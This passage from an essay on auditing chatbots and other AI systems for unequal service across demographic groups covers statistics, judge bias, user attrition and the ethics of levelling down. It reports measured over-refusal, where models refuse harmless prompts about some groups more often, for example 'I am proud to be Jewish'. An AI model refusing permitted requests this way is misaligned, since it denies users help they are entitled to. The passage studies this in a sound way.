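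Showing that a gap is absent or too small to matter takes a different test. Before seeing the results, the auditor decides how large a gap would be tolerable, say 2 percentage points, so that the bound can't be chosen to fit them. *A Calibrated Instrument* sets its bounds this way. The auditor then claims equal service only if the whole margin of error around the measured gap lies within 2 points of zero. If both groups have a true refusal rate of 4 percent, an auditor needs about 1,600 independent prompts per group for an 80 percent chance of passing this test. Most studies that report no significant difference are much too small to support a claim of equality.

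### A significant gap can be trivial

Statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of a gap. With a million prompts per group, a gap between refusal rates of 3.0 and 3.1 percent would be highly significant, yet it amounts to one extra refusal per thousand requests. On *VIBE*'s scale from 0 to 100, one model's difference of 0.57 between male and female voices was significant, while another's difference of 16.44 between accents was not. The gender test had many clips per speaker and only two groups to compare, whereas the accent test had one recording per speaker and six groups.

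The size of a gap and its error margin are more useful when reported in terms of what happens to users. For someone who sends a chatbot ten requests a day, a 2-percentage-point gap in refusal rates would mean 73 extra refusals a year. That would be a minor nuisance if the requests were for birthday poems, but much more serious if they were about medication. As Lum and colleagues point out, no measurement can settle whether a gap is acceptable.

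### Small and intersecting groups

Dividing users by several characteristics at once quickly reduces the data for each group. An audit with 1,440 prompts has 720 for each of two genders. Dividing them further by six accents and three age bands leaves 36 groups with only 40 prompts each, the same number each voice had in the spoken-assistant study.

Some of the worst gaps occur at the intersection of two groups, as with the less educated foreign users in the experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues. To show that a combination of traits has its own effect, a researcher has to compare two gaps, such as the gap between men and women with one accent and the gap between men and women with another. The standard error of that comparison is twice that of the overall gap between men and women in the same data, so detecting an effect of the same size takes four times as many prompts.

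In a test with matched prompts, the auditor can write more prompts for the small groups. That isn't possible with logs of real users. Lum and colleagues warn that leaving out groups with too few people may further marginalise people who are already marginalised. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, propose using regression to estimate how well a system works for intersecting groups. Such methods generally make up for scarce data by using data from larger groups that share some characteristics. For example, an estimate for older women with a Korean accent could draw on results for all older women and for everyone with a Korean accent. The estimate will be steadier, but if older women with a Korean accent get unusually bad service, it can hide part of the problem, so it makes sense to publish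 the group's own rate as well, however wide its error margin.

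## Telling a group's disadvantage from harder tasks and faulty scoring

An auditor who has ruled out chance as the cause of a gap between groups may still not know whether the system serves one group worse. That group may ask more often for things that the system refuses everyone. Its requests may be harder to answer, or the scoring may be less accurate for the answers it receives. People also change how they use a system that fails them, which can hide or create a gap.

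### A different mix of requests

Suppose a chatbot refuses 2 percent of easy requests and 20 percent of sensitive ones, whoever sends them. Group A mostly sends easy requests and group B mostly sends sensitive ones:

| | Easy requests refused | Sensitive requests refused | Total refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 16 of 800 | 40 of 200 | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) |
| Group B | 4 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 164 of 1,000 (16.4%) |

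Group B's refusal rate is almost three times group A's, although the chatbot treats both groups' requests alike. The whole difference comes from the task mix, the proportions of easy, hard, harmless and sensitive requests each group sends.

The test is to compare the groups within each type of request and then average the results using the same proportions for both. For a group C, the adjusted refusal rate is

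r_adj(C) = Σ P(refusal | C, t) × P(t),

where the sum runs over the types of request t, and P(t) is the share of each type among all requests. Here half of all requests are easy and half are sensitive, so the adjusted rate is 11 percent for both groups.

A real gap may be partly due to task mix and partly due to unequal treatment. The auditor can separate the two:

r_B − r_A = Σ (w_B − w_A) × r̄ + Σ w̄ × (r_B,t − r_A,t).

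For each type of request, w_A and w_B are the shares of group A's and group B's requests that are of that type, and w̄ is the average of those shares. The groups' refusal rates for that type are r_A,t and r_B,t, and r̄ is the average of those rates. If the chatbot refused 25 percent of B's sensitive requests instead of 20, the gap would be 14.8 points. Task mix (the first sum) would account for 12.3 points, and unequal treatment (the second sum) for 2.5.

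*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* made this adjustment in an audit of 21 open models. One of its sources was ToxiGen, a collection of about 251,000 machine-written statements about 13 groups. Half of the statements are toxic, but the share varies by group, and models tend to refuse toxic prompts more often. The audit therefore calculated an adjusted refusal rate for each group and subtracted it from the raw rate. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was 1.16 points for people with physical disabilities and −0.96 for women, so task mix alone accounted for a gap of about two points between the two groups. No other adjustment on ToxiGen was larger, and many models had adjustments close to zero.

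The audit explains these numbers in two incompatible ways. Its text says a nonzero number is a sign that task mix has distorted the raw rate, while the caption to its results says a positive number is a sign that the model over-protects the group. Only the first reading fits the formula. In the example above, subtracting B's adjusted rate from its raw rate gives 5.4 points, even though the chatbot doesn't treat B differently.

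The harmless prompts alone give better evidence of unequal treatment, because the balance of toxic and harmless prompts can't affect the results. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6 percent of ToxiGen's harmless prompts overall, but 16.3 percent of those about Jewish people and 11.5 percent of those about Latinos. The users may not belong to the group a prompt mentions, but sometimes they do, as when Llama 3 8B refused a message whose writer said "I am proud to be Jewish".

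Two categories may be too few, however. Harmless statements about one group may be closer to being harmful than harmless statements about another, and then some of the difference would still come from the mix of tasks. Finer matching can address this, but it has its own drawback.

*Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) examined two weeks of searches on Microsoft's Bing, covering 32 million views of a results page. Older users seemed better served on all four measures, such as how often people clicked on a result and stayed there. But older users also searched more often for a particular website, which is usually an unambiguous request. To account for this, Mehrotra and colleagues kept only searches of that kind for which people in every group had typed the same query, seen the same top results and ended on the same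 page.

The differences were much smaller under this method and two less strict ones. Men and women seemed equally satisfied, and older users slightly more satisfied than younger ones. But the strict matching kept only 1.2 million page views, less than 4 percent of the total, and 19,000 of the 16 million different queries. It also required at least ten views of each query from every group, which excluded rare searches, where a search engine probably fails most. The matched comparison is more trustworthy than the raw one but covers much less of what people use the product for.

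### Harder requests

Requests on the same topic can still differ in difficulty. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to think about this for programs that predict an outcome, such as a person's income. They split the average error for each group a into three parts:

error_a = N_a + B_a + V_a.

A model's error on a group is the sum of noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the information available. Bias is the extra error that occurs because the chosen type of model can't capture the group's pattern. Variance is the extra error from training on one particular sample of data rather than another. The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in these three parts.

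The split is useful because each part has a different remedy. More training examples reduce variance, and a more flexible model reduces bias. Neither reduces noise, which falls only if the developers collect new information about each case. To estimate how much more data would help, Chen and colleagues trained models on larger and larger samples and fitted a curve to each group's error:

error_a(n) = α_a × n^(−β_a) + δ_a.

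Here n is the number of training examples, α_a and β_a describe how quickly the error falls, and δ_a is the error that more data of the same kind can't remove.

In census data, a model missed high earners more often among women than among men. This gap fell by 40 percent when the training sample grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, and a curve fitted to the results suggested that about four percentage points would remain with unlimited data. For book reviews, the gap between male and female authors might disappear with more reviews of the less represented gender. A model that predicted deaths in intensive care from doctors' and nurses' notes had error rates between 12 and 30 percent for cancer patients, depending on their ethnic group. White patients made up 71 percent of that data but did not have the lowest overall error, so a group's share of the data doesn't alone determine how well a model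 works for it.

The split applies only partly to chatbots. The closest equivalent to noise is a request that leaves out information a good answer needs, such as "Is this safe to take with alcohol?" without the name of the drug. But a chatbot can ask for the name, so the user may have to do extra work instead of getting a bad answer. Many requests also have no single right answer, so there is no best possible predictor to compare with. Measuring variance requires training the same model many times on different samples, which is far too expensive for a large language model.

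Noise doesn't depend on the model, so it cancels out when an auditor compares two models' gaps on the same requests. If one chatbot has a large gap and another has none, it is possible to answer the requests equally well for both groups. On the Filipino version of the quiz on misconceptions, for instance, DeepSeek V3 lost 27 points relative to English and GPT-5 lost none.

If some model avoids a gap, the gap is fixable, but a gap that every current model shows may be fixable too. When every model shows the gap, people can serve as the comparison instead. A shop assistant would understand "This jacket machine washable?", so missing information doesn't explain Rufus's failures on questions that omit "to be".

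### Scoring that is less accurate for one group

Suppose a chatbot fails 10 percent of requests from each of two groups, A and B, and a model judge catches 90 percent of those failures. The judge also wrongly fails 2 percent of good answers to A and 8 percent of good answers to B, perhaps because it marks down plain wording. Out of 1,000 answers to each group, it fails 90 bad answers for both, plus 18 good ones for A and 72 for B. The measured failure rates are 10.8 percent for A and 16.2 percent for B, and the 5.4-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors on good answers.

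A sample of answers that people have checked can correct this. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from 1978, which statisticians have long used for imperfect medical tests:

f = (m − w) / (c − w),

where f is the true failure rate, m is the rate the judge measured, c is the share of real failures that the judge catches and w is the share of good answers that it wrongly fails. The checked sample supplies c and w. For group A, this gives (0.108 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 10 percent. For group B, it gives (0.162 − 0.08) / (0.90 − 0.08), which is also 10 percent.

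Each group needs its own checked sample. If the auditor pooled the two samples and used the average w of 5 percent for both groups, the corrected rates would be 6.8 and 13.2 percent. The gap would be 6.4 points, larger than before the correction. Lee and colleagues show that a sample from elsewhere can be good enough if the judge's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right, but here the mistakes also depend on the group.

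Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same danger in comparisons between models. A perfect judge has a c − w of 1, and a useless one has 0. On biology questions, one judge's c − w was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Using a single correction for both models could make the more accurate one appear less accurate, with an error margin that excluded the true value. Fiedler didn't study groups of users, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

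The checking also takes more work than auditors may expect. With 300 checked answers per group, the corrected gap in the example has a margin of error of 4.3 points, no matter how many more answers the judge scores. Using only the people's verdicts would give a margin of 4.8 points, so a judge that makes this many mistakes adds very little precision when real failures are rare.

There is good evidence that judges' mistakes vary by language. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave eight automatic scorers the same requests and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. For the four scorers that were ordinary language models, scores differed between languages by up to half a point on a five-point scale. Hindi and Hebrew got the highest scores, and Italian, French and Spanish got some of the lowest. Languages with less text online generally got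 higher scores. The team tested GPT-4.1-mini separately and found the same tendency.

With a judge like this, a chatbot's answers in Hindi could be half a point worse than its answers in Italian and still get the same average score. The usual check on a judge would miss this, because it only tests whether the judge gives the higher score to the better of two answers in the same language. The judges often passed that check more than 90 percent of the time. Yet when Zhou, Resck and colleagues applied one pass mark to all languages, the share of answers that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points.

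Other studies make the direction of the error hard to predict. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that judges pick the better of two answers most reliably in European languages and least reliably in African ones. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers of ten African languages mostly gave tutoring answers higher scores than GPT-5.2 did, with some of the larger disagreements in Yoruba and Zulu. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that judges give generous scores in such languages, because the comparison covered only African languages, and people may give higher scores than GPT-5.2 in English too.

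Refusals seem easier to score than quality. The two judges in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* agreed almost perfectly on how often models refused harmless prompts (a correlation of 0.99), but much less on how often models complied harmfully (0.36). Two judges can share a mistake, and the paper's human check doesn't settle whether these two did, because its numbers are inconsistent. A person reviewed 50 cases on which the judges had disagreed, and reportedly sided with one judge in 47 and with the other in 41.

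Who checks the sample also affects how accurate a model appears. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared a model's labels with those of individual raters on three datasets. On two, the model's error rate didn't differ significantly between groups of raters. On the third, with one style of prompt, the model disagreed with Black raters 38 percent of the time and with raters from other ethnic groups 23 to 30 percent of the time. A check of those labels without Black raters would have made the model look more accurate than Black raters judged it to be. For questions of tone or helpfulness, the people who check a group's answers should therefore include members of that group.

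An audit of many groups may be unable to collect a large sample for each. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes adjusting a judge's scores for many overlapping groups at once. The method sorts the judge's verdicts by confidence and measures the average error at each level, separately for each group. It then adjusts the scores to bring all of these averages close to zero. On five datasets, it reduced known biases and made the judge more accurate overall. This is promising for audits with many small groups, although no method can correct for mistakes in a group whose answers nobody has checked.

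### Users who adapt or leave

Logs cover only the people who still use the product. Suppose a chatbot fails 10 percent of the time for everyone in group A and for half of group B. The other half of group B writes in a dialect that the chatbot handles badly, and it fails 40 percent of the time for them, so B's average is 25 percent. If four out of five of the dialect writers give up and everyone else stays, B's average drops to 15 percent. The gap in the logs shrinks from 15 points to 5 even though the chatbot hasn't improved.

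Departures can also make the service worse for those who remain. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) describe a system that its developers regularly retrain on its own users' data. The number of users in group k changes according to

λ_k(t + 1) = λ_k(t) × ν(R_k) + b_k,

where λ_k(t) is the number of users at time t, R_k is the group's average loss, ν is the share of users who stay (which falls as the loss rises), and b_k is the number of new users. If 100 people from each group join every month, and 10 percent of A's users and 20 percent of B's leave, the product settles at 1,000 users from A and 500 from B. Each retraining then gives B less weight, which may raise its error rate and drive away more of its users.

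In one simulation, two groups started with the same number of users and almost equally good service. Small random differences built up, and after 500 rounds one group had nearly disappeared and had a high error rate. Hashimoto and colleagues support this with mathematics, simulations and a test of text autocompletion with paid workers. This evidence shows that small differences can grow this way, but not that they do so in commercial chatbots. Companies train their models on much more than their own logs, which probably weakens the effect.

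*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows that a fairness rule can worsen a group's under-representation over time if it equalises something other than what makes people leave. For example, a company that equalised refusal rates might keep losing users from a group that was leaving because of wrong answers.

People who stay may adapt their wording, which also makes the logs look better. Repeated attempts can make the logs look worse. A user who gets a good answer on the third attempt adds two failures to the log, while one who gives up after the first adds only one, even though the system served them worse. It is therefore better to record whether each need was eventually met, and after how many attempts, than to score each message separately.

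A signal of satisfaction, like a judge, needs to be checked separately for each group. Search companies often treat a click as successful if the user stays on the page for more than 30 seconds. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that a slow reader may spend that long on a useless page. If older users read more slowly, this rule could make the service look better for them than it is.

Users who adapt to a product or stop using it can hide a group's disadvantage. To find out how much they hide, an auditor can compare groups from their first day of use, before people adjust, and keep those who leave in the results. Asking people why they left would also help.

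People may benefit unequally from the same chatbot because they use it differently. Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, taught 318 university students either Python or game theory. Two thirds of the students, chosen at random, had access to GPT while they studied, and everyone took the exam without it. Among students with access, those who tried the problem first, questioned GPT's answers or corrected its mistakes did better in the exam than those who copied its answers or ignored it. Students with more prior knowledge were more likely to use GPT in these active ways, as were game theory students from higher-ranked universities.

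The title overstates the result. Among students with access to GPT, taking their behaviour into account reduced the link between background and exam score by 14 to 19 percent in game theory and by 31 to 32 percent in Python, so more than two thirds of the link remained in every case. The remaining link in Python was no longer statistically significant, but only 54 Python students had access to GPT, so this isn't good evidence that the link had disappeared. The experiment also didn't establish that access to GPT helped advantaged students more, because although all four estimates were in that direction, none was statistically significant.

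Yi and colleagues measured learning, not the quality of GPT's answers, and didn't assign students to different ways of working, so their findings don't show that GPT worked worse for anyone. They suggest that an auditor who finds unequal results among real users should look at how people used the system before concluding that its answers were unequal.

### Should an audit adjust for how people write?

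Suppose a chatbot fails 5 percent of clear requests and 25 percent of unclear ones, whoever sends them. One in ten requests from native speakers is unclear, compared with half of those from people still learning the language. The chatbot therefore fails 7 percent of native speakers' requests and 15 percent of learners' requests. If an auditor compares only equally clear requests, the 8-point gap disappears. Researchers disagree about whether this adjustment makes the result more or less valid.

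One argument for adjusting for clarity is that a librarian would also give a poor answer to a vague question. Clarity may be a confounder, a factor that affects the result and differs between the groups but isn't part of what the auditor wants to measure. An auditor who ignores it might conclude that the chatbot treats learners differently when it doesn't. The company would then look for a bias that doesn't exist instead of improving how the chatbot handles unclear requests from all users.

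The argument against adjusting for clarity is that learners write less clearly because they are learners. If unclear writing then gets them worse answers, adjusting for clarity removes the disadvantage that the audit was meant to find. In their study of learners' English, Zhou and colleagues conclude that non-native speakers are probably disadvantaged through the fluency of their prompts. Fluency would then explain how the disadvantage arises, but it would not excuse the worse answers. Adjusting for missing verbs in the Rufus audit would likewise have removed much of the gap for African American English, even though Rufus should have been able to understand the prompts without those verbs.

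Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, put both sides on a more exact footing, though for programs that predict outcomes rather than for chatbots. In their terms, a variable V explains a gap if

{R, Y} ⊥ A | V,

where R is the system's output, Y is the right answer and A is the group. This means that once V is fixed, knowing the group tells you nothing more about the outputs or the right answers. They show that even the best possible predictor will usually have different error rates for different groups, because the groups' circumstances differ. An unadjusted gap is therefore not proof of a bad model.

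But Pfohl and colleagues also show that an adjusted comparison can make a bad model look fine. A system that has no information about the user's group, but handles the input that group tends to send badly, can pass the test however poor it is. For example, a chatbot that failed every message in a certain dialect would show no gap after an adjustment for dialect, since it would fail anyone who wrote that way. The adjusted result can't show whether the messages were really harder or the developers had trained on too few of them. They recommend reporting both the adjusted and unadjusted comparisons, and choosing what to adjust for from knowledge of the causes.

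That seems right, because the two sides are mostly answering different questions:

| What the auditor adjusts for | Question the result answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How often does each group get bad service when its members use the product in their own way? |
| Topic and sensitivity | Would the groups get equal service if they asked for the same kinds of things? |
| Topic and the information in the request | Would they get equal service if they also supplied the same details? |
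| Topic, information, clarity and dialect | Does the system treat two people differently when they send much the same message? |

The unadjusted result is most useful for deciding whether a product works for a group, and the fully adjusted one for checking whether the system reacts to a name or a stated race.

The third row is often the most useful for deciding what to repair, because "unclear" covers two problems. Some requests leave out a fact that any reader would need, while others include all the necessary facts but are worded in a way the system handles badly. People who know the dialect, or who often talk with learners, can tell these apart by reading the requests without seeing the chatbot's answers. If they can tell what the user wanted, the request gave the system enough information, and the auditor shouldn't adjust for the wording.

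None of these questions calls for adjusting for how many messages a user sent or how long they stayed with the product. Bad service makes users send extra messages and leave early, so comparing only users with equally long conversations would hide some of the harm.

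## When worse service is a harm, and what is owed

An auditor who shows that a system serves one group worse hasn't yet shown that the company behind it has wronged anyone. That takes a moral argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. The system serves one group worse than others.
2. The difference sets back the interests of people in that group.
3. The provider could reasonably have avoided the difference.
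4. Therefore, the provider wrongs those people.

Evidence that a group gets worse service usually concerns the group's average. If a chatbot fails 30 percent of one group's requests, some members of that group will still have received only good answers. They have lost nothing so far, though they faced a higher risk of failure, which may itself be grounds for complaint.

Whether the difference sets back anyone's interests depends on what the system got wrong. A delay of 41 milliseconds doesn't, but an answer in Spanish that leaves out the deadline for a mail ballot can lead a voter to miss the deadline and lose their vote.

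It matters whether a gap in service could have been avoided, because people don't usually blame anyone for what nobody could have changed. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) quotes John Rawls's remark that if a situation is unalterable, "the question of justice does not arise". If a rival product doesn't have the same gap, the company could probably have avoided it. It is harder to say what a company could *reasonably* have avoided, since most gaps would probably shrink if it spent enough.

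Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Suppose a volunteer releases a free chatbot for Welsh speakers that also answers in English, but badly. English speakers get worse service, some of them lose by it, and the volunteer could have spent another month improving the English. Hardly anyone would say that the volunteer has wronged them. The argument also needs the premise that the provider owes the users it serves badly a service that works. A company plausibly takes on that duty when it advertises a chatbot to everyone, charges everyone the same price or uses the chatbot to replace its staff.

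### Better than no chatbot at all

A company might reply that it hasn't harmed a user who gets good answers 70 percent of the time, because that user is still better off than with no chatbot. This reply relies on the counterfactual comparative account of harm. As Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event is overall harmful for a person if and only if the person is better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur, meaning the situation most like the real one except that the event didn't happen. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), which announces a paper by the philosopher Adam Wingårdh, describes such accounts as dominant. A historical account instead compares the person's position with their earlier one. On either account, launching a chatbot doesn't harm someone who had no help before and would have none without it.

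However, whether the user was harmed depends on which event we assess. If the event is the company's decision to test only in standard English, the alternative may be a chatbot that also works in the user's dialect, and then the decision did harm the user. But by the same reasoning, a company harms all its users every day by not giving them its most expensive model for free, since they would be better off with it, and it would be odd to say that. Deciding which failures are harmful therefore requires a view about what the company owed its users, as well as an account of harm.

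The counterfactual account also has trouble with backup causes. Suppose a chatbot tells a user to take the wrong dose of a medicine, and the user would otherwise have asked another chatbot that would have made the same mistake. The user would have been no better off without the first chatbot's answer, so on this account the answer did no harm, even if it put the user in hospital. Philosophers have long treated such cases as a serious problem.

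An event can harm someone in one respect without harming them overall. *What it means for an event to harm* defines an event as harming someone "pro tanto" if they would have been better off in some respect without it. If a chatbot helps a user write a hundred letters and then gives one dangerous answer about medication, the user may be better off overall and still have a complaint about that answer.

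Sometimes a chatbot doesn't leave the user better off overall, because without it they would have got help elsewhere. A woman who used to ring a pharmacist may stop once a chatbot has seemed reliable for a few months, so the fair comparison is between the chatbot and the pharmacist. Similarly, if a bank replaces its staffed phone line with a voice assistant that mishears some accents, customers with those accents are worse off than if the bank had changed nothing. In that case the harmful decision may be the bank's rather than the developer's.

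Errors that users can't detect are a further problem, because people act on them. Suppose a good answer is worth one unit to the user and an undetected wrong answer costs three. If the chatbot is right with probability p, the average value of an answer is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3.

Suppose a good answer from a chatbot gives the user 1 unit of benefit and a wrong one does 3 units of harm. A group with a success rate of 90 percent then gains an average of 0.6 units per question. A group with a success rate of 70 percent loses an average of 0.2, so these users would be better off without the chatbot. The break-even point is 75 percent. More generally, if a good answer gives b units of benefit and a wrong one does c units of harm, the chatbot does more good than harm only when the success rate is above c / (b + c). The same product can therefore benefit one group and harm another. An open refusal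 counts as zero, so a badly served group may do better with a chatbot that refuses when unsure than with one that guesses.

If none of this applies, because the user had no other help and can easily spot the errors, the company probably hasn't harmed the user in the counterfactual sense. The user may still have a complaint of unfairness. Parfit describes a comparative kind of justice, in which whether someone suffers an injustice depends on how others fare, and fairness may require giving everyone what one gives to some. Fairlearn's definition also compares users with each other, rather than with how they would fare without the product. The name "quality-of-service harm" is slightly misleading, because some of the cases it covers are unfair but not harmful in the counterfactual sense.

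### Making the service worse for everyone

If the complaint is only that some users get worse service than others, a company could answer it by making the service worse for the others. Philosophers call this levelling down. Parfit used it to object to the view that inequality is bad in itself. If that view is right, removing inequality is an improvement in one way, however it happens. Blinding everyone who can see would then be an improvement in one way, even though it would help no blind person, and many people find that conclusion absurd.

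Most people who value equality also value welfare, and can reply that they would never recommend levelling down. Parfit thinks this doesn't answer the objection, which is that levelling down would not be good in any respect, a stronger claim than that it would be wrong on balance. He repeated this in Parfit (2012), arguing that even a theory with acceptable overall verdicts should not make implausible claims about what can make an outcome better. Larry Temkin accepts that levelling down can be good in one respect. He thinks a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, though he wouldn't blind anybody. He argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that the objection can be resisted.

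Parfit also says egalitarians can avoid the problem by treating equality as something people can claim rather than as a good state of affairs. People who are worse off through no fault of their own may have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim that others be brought down. This fits what badly served users usually want, such as a phone that understands their speech.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that common methods for making software fair tend to level down. They describe an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers can first reclassify borderline Black patients as high risk. This catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms, and eventually there are too many. If a gap remains, the developers can close it only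 by reclassifying some white patients as low risk. The system then misses more cancers among white patients without catching any more among Black patients.

This happens because the methods look for the most accurate model that satisfies a rule of equality. Changing borderline predictions reduces accuracy only slightly, so the most accurate solution is usually to change some in both groups until their results meet at a level in between. Raising the worse-off group to the other group's original level would mean overriding predictions that are more likely to be right. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example from Fairlearn's guide, with slightly more flexible models, on census data about income. They enforced three different rules of equality, and each time the figure rose for the disadvantaged group and fell for the advantaged one. Developers who report only the remaining gap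 can't tell how each group's figure changed.

Chatbot developers don't usually reclassify borderline cases in this way, but they can level down by withdrawing a feature. Suppose a company finds that its chatbot answers medical questions correctly 90 percent of the time in English and 70 percent in Spanish, so it stops the chatbot from answering them in either language. Under the earlier assumption about how much harm wrong answers do, Spanish speakers gain from this, because the answers were doing them more harm than good. English speakers lose a useful service without anyone benefiting from their loss.

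Courts in the United States have often accepted levelling down. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them, and in 1971 the Supreme Court upheld the closure. Mittelstadt and colleagues use this case to show that equal treatment can still express contempt, since the city preferred no pools to integrated ones.

They also allow that levelling down can sometimes be justified, either because it may remove an unfair advantage in a competition for scarce resources, such as college sports funding, or because it can work as a protest. While a lawsuit over same-sex marriage was pending, Benton County in Oregon temporarily stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone, as a step towards issuing them to everyone. Neither justification applies easily to chatbots. A good answer for one user doesn't use up a good answer for another. The closest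 equivalent to the protest would be to delay a launch until the product works for every group, which at least gives the company a reason to fix it.

### Choosing between four versions

The choice of moral rule can change which version of an AI system a company should release. Suppose a company's chatbot serves two groups of equal size, and succeeds on 90 percent of requests from group A and 70 percent of those from group B. The engineers can keep this version or release one of three others.

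| Success rates (A/B) | Gap | Average | Rule that chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/70 (current) | 20 | 80% | None |
| 70/70 | 0 | 70% | Strict equality |
| 88/80 | 8 | 84% | Priority to the worst-off group; 75% minimum for each group |
| 96/74 | 22 | 85% | Highest average |

Under strict equality, 70/70 is the best option, although A loses 20 points and B gains nothing. 96/74 ranks below the current version because the gap grows by two points, even though both groups get better service. That seems a good reason not to use the gap as the only target.

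The real choice is between 88/80 and 96/74. Under a rule that always puts the worst-off group first, 88/80 is better. On Parfit's Priority View, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but a large enough benefit to better-off people can outweigh it. If we move from 96/74 to 88/80, A loses eight points and B gains six, so on this view the move is worthwhile if a point for B counts more than one and a third times as much as a point for A.

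Only the 88/80 version meets the 75 percent minimum. The 96/74 version misses it by one point, which matters if an undetected error does three times as much harm as a good answer does good. In that case, 75 percent is the break-even point, and users in group B would be slightly better off with no chatbot than with that version. A minimum is easiest to defend when it has a basis like this. A 70 percent minimum would let all four versions through, so the company would need another rule to choose between them, while an 85 percent minimum would exclude all four.

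Mittelstadt and colleagues favour "minimum rate constraints", which are similar to Fairlearn's bounded group loss. On the census data, they raised the disadvantaged group's rate to match the other group's, without lowering the other group's rate. Equalising rates this way typically reduces overall accuracy more than raising one and lowering the other. They would allow a loss to one group only if it is necessary to help another. By that test, A's two-point loss in the 88/80 version is acceptable if the engineers couldn't have reached 90/80.

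There is also a philosophical case for requiring only a minimum. Crisp (2003) objects in *Equality, priority, and compassion* that the priority view can favour small benefits for people who are already well off over substantial benefits for others. If a chatbot's success rates were 99 and 98 percent for two groups, it would be strange to insist that the next improvement go to the group at 98. A minimum avoids that, but it would also permit rates of 99 and 75 percent, and users in the group at 75 could reasonably object if the company could easily do better. Minimums therefore work best together with a limit on the gap, provided the company doesn't meet the limit by making the service worse for the better-served group.

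### Groups that cost more to serve

The four versions in the example cost the same, but in practice some groups cost more to serve. Suppose a company can afford either to raise the success rate by ten percentage points for 100,000 speakers of a dialect or to raise it by one point for ten million other users. If everyone sends 100 requests a year, the dialect project produces a million more good answers a year and the general one produces ten million more.

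A company that wants the highest average will choose the general project, while one that always puts the worst-off group first will choose the dialect project, however few people speak the dialect. Parfit says that helping the worse off is more urgent "even if they are harder to help", but on his view the company should choose the dialect project here only if each good answer for those speakers counts more than ten times as much. That weighting is hard to accept if the answers are about running shoes, but easier if the chatbot is currently giving those speakers dangerous medical advice.

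The effort a company should reasonably make depends on what its errors do to people, whether they can get help elsewhere and how much the company can afford. Cost is a fair reason to leave part of a gap open, but a poor reason for never having looked for one. Harvey and colleagues found Rufus's trouble with missing verbs by typing questions into a phone app. Amazon could easily have done the same before launch. Some repairs are also cheap at first, as Serval's experiment with French text suggests.

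Fixing a product may burden the people it serves badly. In a blog post about improving its speech-to-text software, Microsoft (2022) wrote that it had faced hard questions about how to collect data from communities respectfully. People may not want to hand over recordings of their voices to fix a product that serves them badly, and a company that needs their help should expect to pay for it.

People also disagree about whether a group's history strengthens its claim. One side points out that a Black American whose speech the software transcribes badly may also have faced discrimination from landlords, employers and schools. The bad transcript adds to that treatment and can carry the same message of inferiority. Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise fairness measures for ignoring this background. The other side can reply that someone who stammers, or who speaks a rare dialect with no history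 of persecution, gets the same bad transcript and needs a working one just as much.

In his lecture, Parfit separates three kinds of people who might deserve priority: those who are worse off over their whole lives, those who are worse off now, and those with the most urgent needs. A wealthy executive who is still learning English may be among a chatbot's worst-served users without being badly off in any other way. It seems that any badly served user has a claim to a product that works, whatever their group's history, but that this history can affect who comes first when the company can't fix everything at once. It can also help the company decide where to look for poor service, since groups that have faced discrimination are often missing from the data.

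### What providers and deployers should do

Often one company makes a model and another offers it to users. A retailer may build a shopping assistant on OpenAI's model, for instance, and if the assistant fails on some dialects, each company can blame the other. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) divides the duties between providers, who make a general-purpose model available to others, and deployers, who build it into a product.

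They don't propose a maximum gap or a minimum success rate. What counts as fair depends on the use, they argue, and the provider of a general-purpose model doesn't know all its uses in advance. They propose duties to gather and share information instead:

| | Should disclose | Should study or test |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Which companies use the model, and for what | How choices in training affect fairness later, and which biases survive further training |
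| Deployer | Which social groups its users belong to, how it personalises answers, and what people use the product for | How well the product works, before and after release, with real and artificial data, and with both internal and outside testers |

Knowing who uses a model would help researchers trace a failure to its source. It would also show when many products share one model, which might give the same person poor service from a bank, a school and an employer.

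Raman and colleagues recognise that collecting data on users' identities carries risks, especially for people whom exposure could endanger, such as non-citizens. They suggest keeping such data separate and showing it only to auditors or public agencies where necessary. They would also scale the duties to a company's resources and to the harm its product could do, so that the rules don't favour the largest firms. In their view, a provider that can't afford the research should disclose more so that outsiders can do it.

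The proposal deals well with harms that users don't notice. A complaints system depends on people knowing something went wrong, but someone who has never seen another user's answers can't know theirs are worse. Raman and colleagues therefore want companies to audit for unequal treatment as well as wait for reports.

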